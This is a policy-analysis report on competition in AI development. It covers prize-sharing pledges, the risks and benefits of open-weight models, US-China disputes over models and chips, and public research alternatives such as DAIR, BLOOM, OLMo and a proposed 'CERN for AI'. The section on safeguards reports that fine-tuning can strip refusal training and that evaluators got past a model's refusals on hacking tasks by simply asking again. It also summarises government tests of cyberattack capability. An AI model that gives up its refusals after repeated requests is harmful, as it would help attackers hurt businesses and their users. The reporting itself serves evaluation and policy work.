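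The number of Anthropic's large business customers still grew almost eightfold in the first nine months of 2026. The dispute evidently did not drive businesses away, but they may have chosen Claude because it was good at their work, not because they trusted the company.

### Sharing the prize

Another way to slow the race is to make winning less valuable. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that the clause could also make the race safer.

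Bova and colleagues added a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model that requires the winner to give away much of the prize. Each company then gains less by winning and loses less if a rival wins. This gives the runner-up less reason to take risks to get ahead, so the leader can be more careful.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the leader's advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, and the assumption that companies value a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. A payoff of 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

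| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The leader gains by pledging most of its profits because a smaller prize it is sure to keep is worth more than a large one it will probably destroy. Bova and colleagues found that companies usually have more to gain from a pledge when the race is more dangerous.

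The result depends on companies caring a great deal about the good causes. In Bova and colleagues' standard case, where two companies don't yet know who is ahead, pledging the whole prize benefits them only if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. A philanthropic founder might value it that much, but shareholders who bought Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation presumably wanted to keep the profits.

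Every serious competitor, including Chinese companies, would also have to sign the clause. Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only once they all have, so that no company takes on the burden of safety while a rival stays out. The winner could still break its promise, and a company with extremely powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce it. Sharing money would also not remove the incentive to win for power or fame.

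Gan's results support the general idea that a smaller prize reduces risk. When he halved the prize's share of the industry's final value in his model, the risk with three racing companies fell from 75% to 49%, a larger drop than from removing one of the companies.

### When fewer rivals would help

The case for fewer companies is strongest when a disaster would ruin the company that caused it. A monopoly would then take most of the loss into account, while one of many rivals might take the risk because it expects another company to take it anyway. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the race to AGI stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin. If outsiders bear them, even a monopoly has little reason to be careful.

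Making companies pay for harm would help in either case. Choi and colleagues calculate that a monopoly releases its product at the best time for society when it pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefits. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of the company's profit, the company should pay for a quarter of any harm. If it paid for all of the harm, it might hold back a product worth the risk. With two companies, this rule is no longer enough, because each may still release its product too early in order to get ahead of the other.

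More competition will probably make AI safer when customers can tell whether a product is safe and would suffer if it were not. Tsoy's travel agencies, for example, have good reason to avoid a chatbot that gives bad advice. But the think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the way companies sell AI can affect how much users care about safety.

The number of rivals matters less when the reward for being first is small. Choi and colleagues list the difficulty of changing supplier as one source of that reward, because an AI assistant that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. Rules that let customers take their data and settings to a rival would make an early lead less valuable and a dominant company easier to leave, so both sides of the argument have reason to support them. But such rules would do little about another advantage that Choi and colleagues describe, which is that the company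 with the best AI can use it to build the next model faster.

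## Does releasing AI models openly weaken the race or speed it up?

When a company releases its AI model openly, being first becomes less valuable because others can soon offer something similar. The release also helps competitors catch up, which leaves the leader less time to be careful. So far, open releases seem to have done more to keep companies hurrying than to slow them down. But much depends on what a company publishes and whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind them.

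### Degrees of openness

Companies use the word "open" for very different things.

| What the developer shares | What outsiders can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Copy the methods, if they have the chips and data | Use or examine the model itself |
| Use of the model through an app or paid service | Use it and test its answers | Look inside it, or keep it if the developer withdraws it |
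| The weights | Run it privately, adapt it, study its inner workings, remove its safeguards | Check what it learned from, or rebuild it |
| Weights, training data and code | Trace faults to the data and rebuild the model | Rebuild a large model without a great deal of computing power |

Most of the well-known "open" models are only open-weight, so people outside the company still don't know what is in the training data, which was a complaint in Gebru's 2021 paper. To find out, they need a fully open model, which some public and non-profit groups build. Open weights also do not necessarily come with an unrestricted right to modify or redistribute the model, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

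Even so, open weights benefit users in several ways, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or retire it. Some safety research, including work by AISI, also requires access to the weights.

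### What Bostrom expected

Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, later considered openness by itself in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected it to do good in the short run, because software costs almost nothing to copy, but he worried about the final stage of a race to build AI that surpasses people. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be near the front.

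Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a safety system after the AI itself works. It can do this and stay in first place if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it would lose first place to a competitor that skipped the work. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely one of them will skip it. A safeguard that makes the AI run much more slowly causes the same problem.

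Some people hope that many AI systems from different developers would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, partly because systems built from the same public code may share the same flaw.

He also saw two ways openness could make AI safer. First, outsiders can examine the work, which he thought would help safety more than capability. Developers find out quickly when a model is weak, but they can go on believing that an unsafe one is safe. Safety also benefits everyone, so outsiders have relatively more reason to work on it than a company does. Second, openness could reduce the motive to rush, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

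Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about a company's goals and how it is run, because it builds trust. He considered publishing code and research riskier, because it could help rivals catch up with the leading developer. He favoured letting outsiders help with safety and supervise a company's plans without requiring the company to publish everything. This resembles the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

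He was writing mainly about code and scientific ideas, not weights. A rival that receives a model's weights also gets the result of all the computing time used to train it for free, but it does not get the chips needed to train the next model.

### A worked example

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the leader's safety as *s* = *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is enmity, which is lower when companies mind less if a rival wins. A narrower lead therefore reduces safety, while a weaker motive to rush increases it. Suppose that openness cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1.

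| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed development | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Open, with enmity unchanged | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Open, with less enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Openness cuts the lead by two-thirds, so it makes the race safer only if it cuts enmity by more than two-thirds. An enmity of 0.25 means that a company benefits three-quarters as much from a rival's safe success as from its own. A university that mainly wants a cure for cancer might value a rival's success that highly, but investors who paid for a share of one company's profits probably would not.

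The two effects also happen at different times. The lead shrinks as soon as competitors download the weights, but enmity falls only if they trust the developer to keep sharing. Bostrom pointed out that a promise to keep publishing is not credible if the developer can stop whenever it likes. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, but according to Epoch AI, its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, is available only through Meta's service. OpenAI also withholds the weights of its strongest models.

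The example assumes that the leader publishes its model. At present the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed, and the strongest open-weight models come from companies further back. When one of those companies publishes a model, the gap between first and second place hardly changes. But many more companies can then offer products nearly as good as the leaders', so the leaders have less time to profit from their lead.

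Releasing models openly could slow companies down, because there is less to win, or speed them up, because they have to stay ahead to earn anything. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests it speeds them up, since open-weight developers take about six months to match a closed model. But newer closed models also make older ones obsolete, so open weights only partly explain this dependence.

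### How competitors reacted to DeepSeek

The best-known test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an analysis from that month, which found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. R1 arrived four months after OpenAI had shown an early version of o1. By contrast, open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

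Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His post is the most direct evidence that an open release made a competitor hurry, but it is only a statement. Although OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, within days, it had announced that date in December.

Amodei argued in an essay that cheaper training methods lead companies to spend more on training because better AI is worth so much to them. The building boom that followed fits his prediction, because companies would not have spent so much if they thought better AI had become less valuable. They might have spent as much without DeepSeek, since they were already building quickly.

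Altman also said that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, two days before it released GPT-5. This made OpenAI more open, but only with a model that did not threaten its main product. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150.

R1 took few customers from its competitors, at least at first. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That must be an exaggeration, but it suggests that competitors reacted more to what R1 showed was possible than to lost sales. Cloutier and colleagues think newer open-weight models are different, because they can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

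### How far behind are open-weight models?

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. It measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same score, not how long open-weight developers would need to reach today's best score. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

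The Artificial Analysis index shows the same difference. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. It matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Its data were limited, and open-weight models may score worse on private tests if the companies hosting them run them poorly.

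For public safety, the lag in hacking ability matters most. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it performed only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

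In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) took the result as a sign that the "lawless openly diffused frontier" was catching up with the models that companies can control. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, using its own index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Because the two studies used different tests, comparing them cannot show whether the gap has widened again, but the October figure does not support the idea that it is closing quickly.

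AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag also limits what a careful company can achieve alone. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, reached its first outside users in April 2026. If a lag of six to seven months held, anyone could download an equally capable model before the end of the year. AISI warned that its results could not predict this, because Mythos was an unusually large jump in capability. But a company that expects such a release has less to gain from holding its own model back for longer.

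### What happens to the safeguards

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block users, repair a weak safeguard and withdraw a model. OpenAI started replacing the flattering version of GPT-4o within a few days. Nobody can do these things once thousands of people have copied the weights. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily.

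In AISI's tests, the safeguards hardly hindered the testers even without such changes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help write software for attacks and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models. It also found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. That helps businesses that use the model as supplied, but it doesn't protect people from criminals who remove the safeguards.

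The two governments' institutes then tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot launched in July 2026. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would often be harder.

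The institutes turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, so open weights may be more dangerous than the gap in ability suggests.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. They turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

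These tests show what someone could do with an open-weight model, not what damage has occurred. The largest publicly known AI break-in of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's closed models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. In an emergency, a defender can run an open-weight model on private computers without asking a competitor for access. But defenders must also install fixes before attackers strike, and the Firefox study shows how little time they may have.

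### Do open models spread power?

When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, he said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that closed systems are the greater danger in the short term, because a few companies would control the AI through which people get most of their information.

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disputed the idea that open release spreads power. They accepted that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on some systems. But a small company with free weights still needs computing power, data and customers, and large firms control most of each. It will probably also write its software with free tools from Meta or Google. On this view, open release can even strengthen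 the large firms, because outsiders improve their technology without pay and train themselves to use it.

Kimi K3 shows how much computing power still matters. Its 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. No single AI chip has that much, so most small businesses that want to use the model will have to rent computers from a cloud company. Bostrom expected something similar. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence will tend to follow existing wealth.

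Defenders of open models can reply that a business does not need to own a data centre to benefit. If several cloud companies offer the same model, none can charge much more than the others, and customers can leave without rebuilding their products, as some already do. The Week's *AI* quoted an American technology executive as saying that companies did not need the expensive models, only "something good enough". In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

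The success of Chinese developers is another reply. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 25 times as high. Yet this advantage in computing power has given the American companies a lead of only months. If Chinese developers got there partly by copying American models, as American officials claim, their success is weaker evidence that a company could compete independently.

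The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Open weights weaken a company's power over its customers, who can go elsewhere. They do much less to weaken its power over future AI development, since only a company with enormous computing resources can train the next frontier model. Widder, Whittaker and West are right that open weights will not produce many new frontier companies. That may be good for safety, since most formal models of the AI race predict more risk as the number of such companies grows.

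### Why companies give models away

A company can profit from giving away one product if doing so increases demand for another that it sells. Bostrom's example was a software firm that gives away its program to sell more advice and technical support. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers, and every open-weight model needs both. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) noted this commercial interest when the two companies opposed limits on open models.

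Nvidia went further in September 2026, when it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the platform open. Nvidia already sells most open-model developers their chips, and the purchase would also give it control of the main site where they share models. This supports what Widder, Whittaker and West wrote about distribution. Nvidia could, for example, make models that run best on its chips easier to find. But developers can copy their weights to another site, so Nvidia would have less control than the owner of a phone's app store.

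Chinese companies have other reasons to release their models openly. American export controls limit their access to the best chips, so they benefit when developers around the world make their models run better on weaker hardware. Open release also helps them win users who might not trust a closed Chinese service. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the approach suits a company "trying to catch or displace an incumbent". According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have given up revenue to win users and recognition abroad.

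These motives explain why companies release models openly at some times and not others. A company behind the leaders gains attention by publishing its weights and has little to lose. If it catches up, its weights become worth selling, so it has a reason to keep the next set private. The drop in enmity that Bostrom hopes for depends on companies continuing to share when they have the most to lose by it.

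### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3 drew attention in July 2026 because it reportedly matched some of the best American models at a fraction of the price. A White House official said that its developer, Moonshot, had used banned Nvidia chips and had "distilled" American models, meaning it had trained its own model on their answers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. GZERO Media reported that Moonshot denied the distillation charge and that several researchers doubted it was technically plausible.

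If the accusation is true, keeping weights private does not stop rivals from learning from a model, because anyone who can query it can collect its answers. Closed companies can limit this by blocking suspicious customers, but selling access to a model still reveals some of how it behaves.

The Trump administration considered putting Chinese AI companies on a list that would block Americans from accessing their models without a licence. It had discussed similar measures a year earlier, but officials who feared harming innovation blocked them, according to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*.

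The American industry split over the idea, and almost everyone in the argument stood to gain from the policy they preferred. Dean Ball of OpenAI said the Chinese approach amounted to "full AI communism" because it would turn AI into a public utility instead of a product. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the administration to oppose restrictions. In a separate letter, 200 smaller companies argued that a ban would hurt American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, who founded an AI infrastructure company, said restrictions would be "great for Anthropic" because everyone would have to pay for its models.

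The case against a ban is strong when it comes to hacking, because the weights are already public and an attacker in another country can download them whatever American law says. A ban could do more about hidden faults, which a bank using open weights can't fully check for because the weights come without the training data. But the government could address that with rules for banks and other sensitive users, without forbidding the models to everyone else.

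In November the American government tightened its controls on chips rather than on model weights. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. This doesn't restrict existing open-weight models, but it makes it harder for Chinese companies to train new ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American AI companies were also cracking down on methods their Chinese rivals rely on.

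China may restrict the models too. In October its commerce ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the largest models, including their weights. The rule would cover any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks among the world's ten best on various measures. Shivam reported that companies could still sell access to such models over the internet without a licence, so the rule would favour closed services over open weights.

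The draft may be milder than it looks, because the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Companies must already register some exports, but the scope of the rules was still unsettled five days after the consultation closed on 15 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. As ChinaTalk pointed out, this gives Chinese companies a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rules take effect.

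## Can shared, public or independent research offer an alternative to the large firms?

A company that gives its model away can keep the next one private. Researchers who want a more dependable alternative have founded their own institutes, organised volunteers and asked governments to pay for AI. The table compares these efforts.

| Alternative | Who pays | Who decides | What it built | What it changed |
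|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent institute (DAIR) | Charitable foundations | Its researchers, with the communities they study | Datasets, language projects, studies of working conditions | Published evidence that companies had little reason to collect |
| Volunteer projects (BLOOM, Aya) | The French state for BLOOM's computing, the company Cohere for Aya | Working groups for BLOOM, Cohere's research lab for Aya | Multilingual models and datasets | More material for neglected languages |
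| Public and non-profit models (OLMo, Apertus) | Philanthropy, governments and Nvidia | A non-profit institute, Swiss universities | Fully open models | Outsiders can study a model together with its training data |
| Joint public laboratory | Governments, if they agree | Member countries | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

### The Distributed AI Research Institute

Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) described it as a "community-rooted" institute that would counter the influence of large technology companies on AI. Its researchers can publish without first asking a product team.

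The institute is "distributed" in that staff stay in their own communities and study problems that affect them, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge Big Tech’s control over AI research*. In an early project, researchers in South Africa used satellite images and image-recognition software to study how segregation has outlasted apartheid. They had to label the townships themselves, because official data put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category.

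DAIR also studies data workers, the people who label training data and remove violent or abusive posts from social media. In 2024 it published the Data Workers' Inquiry with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. Fifteen workers from several countries investigated their own workplaces and described exploitation by the technology industry. Workers may tell a colleague things they would hide from a professor or an employer. But accounts from fifteen people who chose to take part can't show how common the abuses are, and publishing the accounts doesn't by itself raise workers' pay.

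The institute's language projects address a complaint in Gebru's 2021 paper, that researchers neglect most of the world's languages. In July 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $1 million over three years for the Huniki Federation, a cooperative of African start-ups that offer services in neglected African languages. Gebru said in the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* that DAIR wants to build "the alternative tech future that we want", so she doesn't see its job as criticism alone.

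DAIR started with $3.7 million from five foundations, according to a Washington Post article quoted by the Civic Tech Field Guide. *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance* gave the sum as $3 million and named only four of the five foundations. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, about 196,000 times the $3.7 million.

The 196,000-fold difference between the two sums shows that an institute like DAIR can't train a frontier model, but it doesn't measure the institute's influence. The sums are five years apart, and most of the companies' money buys chips and buildings, while an institute mainly pays people. Criticism can also cost little. Gebru's tests of face-analysis software needed photographs and access to products already on sale, and the Washington Post credited her research with prompting companies such as Amazon to change their practices.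 Such work is most effective when outsiders can test the product and the company cares about embarrassment, and much less effective when the evidence is held inside the company.

Foundation money also has conditions. Ford's $1 million is for one project, and a foundation that loses interest in AI can stop paying. Relying on funders that do not sell AI frees DAIR from the conflict of interest that Gebru faced at Google but leaves the institute small.

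### BLOOM and Aya

BigScience, a year-long research workshop that began in 2021, tried to build a large language model without a large technology company. More than 1,000 researchers took part, most of them volunteers. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French state provided about €3 million worth of computing time on a public supercomputer near Paris. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Hugging Face after Google fired her, contributed to the project.

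The volunteers divided into working groups, and speakers of different languages helped choose the training text. Their language model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. It covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it under a licence that banned certain harmful uses.

BLOOM showed that a public grant and a loose group of researchers could produce a model the size of GPT-3, two years after OpenAI did. But size turned out to be a poor target. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, researchers at DeepMind reported that training makes the best use of a given amount of computing at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. BLOOM was trained on about 2. A smaller model trained on more text would have been better and cheaper to run, but the volunteers had already spent months planning around the larger one.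 Several companies made the same mistake, but they could afford to train replacements. ChatGPT appeared four months after BLOOM and took most of the public's attention.

The Aya project, which published its first model in February 2024, had a more limited aim. Almost 3,000 researchers in 119 countries helped produce a model that follows instructions in 101 languages, more than half of which have little digital text. Volunteers wrote and corrected about 204,000 examples of questions and answers in 65 languages. The project started with a 13-billion-parameter model that Google had already released, and trained it further on these examples and on a much larger collection of translated and adapted ones. In the project's own tests, Aya did better than an instruction-following version of BLOOM on most tasks.

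Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, led Aya through its non-profit research lab. The lab provided the volunteers with engineers, computers and a deadline, and anyone could use the first model and its data for free. But Cohere released later Aya models under a licence that forbids commercial use. An African start-up could therefore build a product on the first model but would need Cohere's permission to build one on its successors. Volunteers can supply knowledge that a company lacks, such as how people really speak Yoruba, without gaining a say in what the company does next. Hugging Face, which coordinated BLOOM, has also become less independent, because Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2026.

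### OLMo and Apertus

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, builds the OLMo models. Ai2 publishes their weights, training data and code, along with a tool that searches the training data for passages matching a model's answer. If OLMo repeats a false claim, a researcher can check whether the claim appeared in the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT.

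Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 with similar openness. Its training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, and the developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

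6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations for training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, training Grok 4 took about 80 times as many. The largest version of OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, training Grok 4 took more than 400 times as many calculations as training this model.

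Ai2 estimated that the computing for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, the roughly six million chip-hours used for the larger Apertus model would cost about $12 million. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or, for Apertus, the Swiss supercomputer itself.

Both models are far behind the best commercial ones. Apertus's developers found it about level with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was more than a year older, on tests of general language understanding, but weaker at mathematics and programming. Ai2 claimed only that OLMo 3 had narrowed the gap to the best open-weight models of its size, which were well behind the frontier. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen from 150 when Apertus appeared to 174.

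Many users don't need a frontier model, but OLMo's small size limits what researchers can learn from it. Someone who uses OLMo to study how a model memorises text can't be sure that a model trained with 400 times as much computation behaves the same way.

Public models also rely on the industry for their equipment. In August 2025, Ai2 won $152 million to build open models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't compete with Ai2 to sell chatbots, so its conflict of interest is milder than Google's was with Gebru, but it gains whenever more people train models on its chips.

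### A joint laboratory like CERN

Some researchers think governments should close this gap by pooling their money. Their model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Science|Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts how 12 countries founded it by treaty after the Second World War, because none of them alone could match the United States or the Soviet Union.

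People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five separate concepts for such a laboratory and found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. A centre that lends computers to universities would cost far less than one that trains frontier models, but it would also affect the race much less.

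The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed the more ambitious kind of shared AI laboratory. According to its paper *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses, roughly ten times what the EU's existing programme of public AI computing offered. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes that the first members be EU countries and their close partners, possibly including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. One board of independent experts would check that the work served the laboratory's mission, and another would advise on building and releasing larger models, but the member countries would have the final say. Other countries could join later at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology.

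In support of the laboratory, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that competing in large general-purpose models takes more investment than any single European player can make, and that Europe can't rely on foreign companies or regulation alone to make AI trustworthy. A public laboratory could also do safety research that customers would not pay for, and let outsiders use the results. It would not have to release a model to please investors.

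A public laboratory might still hurry to please governments. The think tank wanted the laboratory to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026, which would have made it another entrant in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three companies with an enmity of 1 face a 75% risk of disaster. Adding a public laboratory as a fourth competitor raises the risk to 80%. If two of the three companies instead merged into the laboratory, the risk would fall to 67%. A laboratory that cared less about winning would add less risk, but it could reduce the number of competitors only if existing ones joined it or stopped. The European plans include no way to make American companies do either.

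The timetable is another weakness. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said she wanted to replicate CERN's success and announced €200 billion of AI investment, including private money. But Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reported that the Commission regarded the comparison as symbolic, and that Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might have only a limited role. A year later Holger Hoos, a German AI professor, and his colleague Morten Irgens were still asking for a single research centre instead of scattered computing sites, in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). CERN's largest particle collider took about 14 years from approval to first operation. Physicists could wait because no company was competing to find the same particles. In AI, the leader on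 Epoch AI's index changes within weeks. A treaty organisation that spent three years choosing a site would open with outdated chips.

Security would conflict with the openness that made CERN successful. Physicists there publish their results and welcome visitors from many countries. A laboratory with a model that could break into banks would have to protect the model's weights from theft, including by people working for its own member governments. Five campuses are easier to guard than fifty, but using fewer sites also concentrates everything worth stealing in a few places.

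If the laboratory overtook the companies, a few governments would control the most powerful AI in the world. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive such as Mark Zuckerberg. But governments also have armies and police, and countries outside the project would have no vote. The proposed expert boards would only advise, so they might not be able to stop member countries that agreed to misuse the technology. Tiered membership would protect secrets, but it would permanently leave some members with less power than others.

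In October 2026 CERN announced that it would build an AI model for particle physics with the company Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The model will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text, and should replace some of the specialised programs that identify particles. CERN said the whole physics community could share the advances. Mistral gains access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets. The partners disclosed no budget or timetable. The project shows that a public laboratory with valuable data has something to bargain with even if it has few chips, though it doesn't challenge the frontier companies.

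### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began as a non-profit alternative to the large firms. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

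In terms of the race models, such a promise removes a competitor at the most dangerous moment. But the same Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. The company needed vast sums to stay there, and its investors expected a return.

The promise once had some legal support. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI converted that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. One condition, according to Delaware News (2025), was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out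 its mission.

OpenAI's agreement with California is more specific about procedure than about the promise to help a rival. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI will publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will follow, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. The memorandum covers only its parties, so California could take OpenAI to court under it, but a rival that wanted OpenAI's help could not.

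In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It added that the promise would legally bind OpenAI only if the company wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

Another clause may matter more, because it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. If stepping aside counts as a safety decision, the directors could not refuse merely because it would cost investors money. But OpenAI has not publicly defined the scope of "safety and security". The non-profit that controls the company could also urge it to step aside, but *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of the non-profit's 11 directors on the company's board too.

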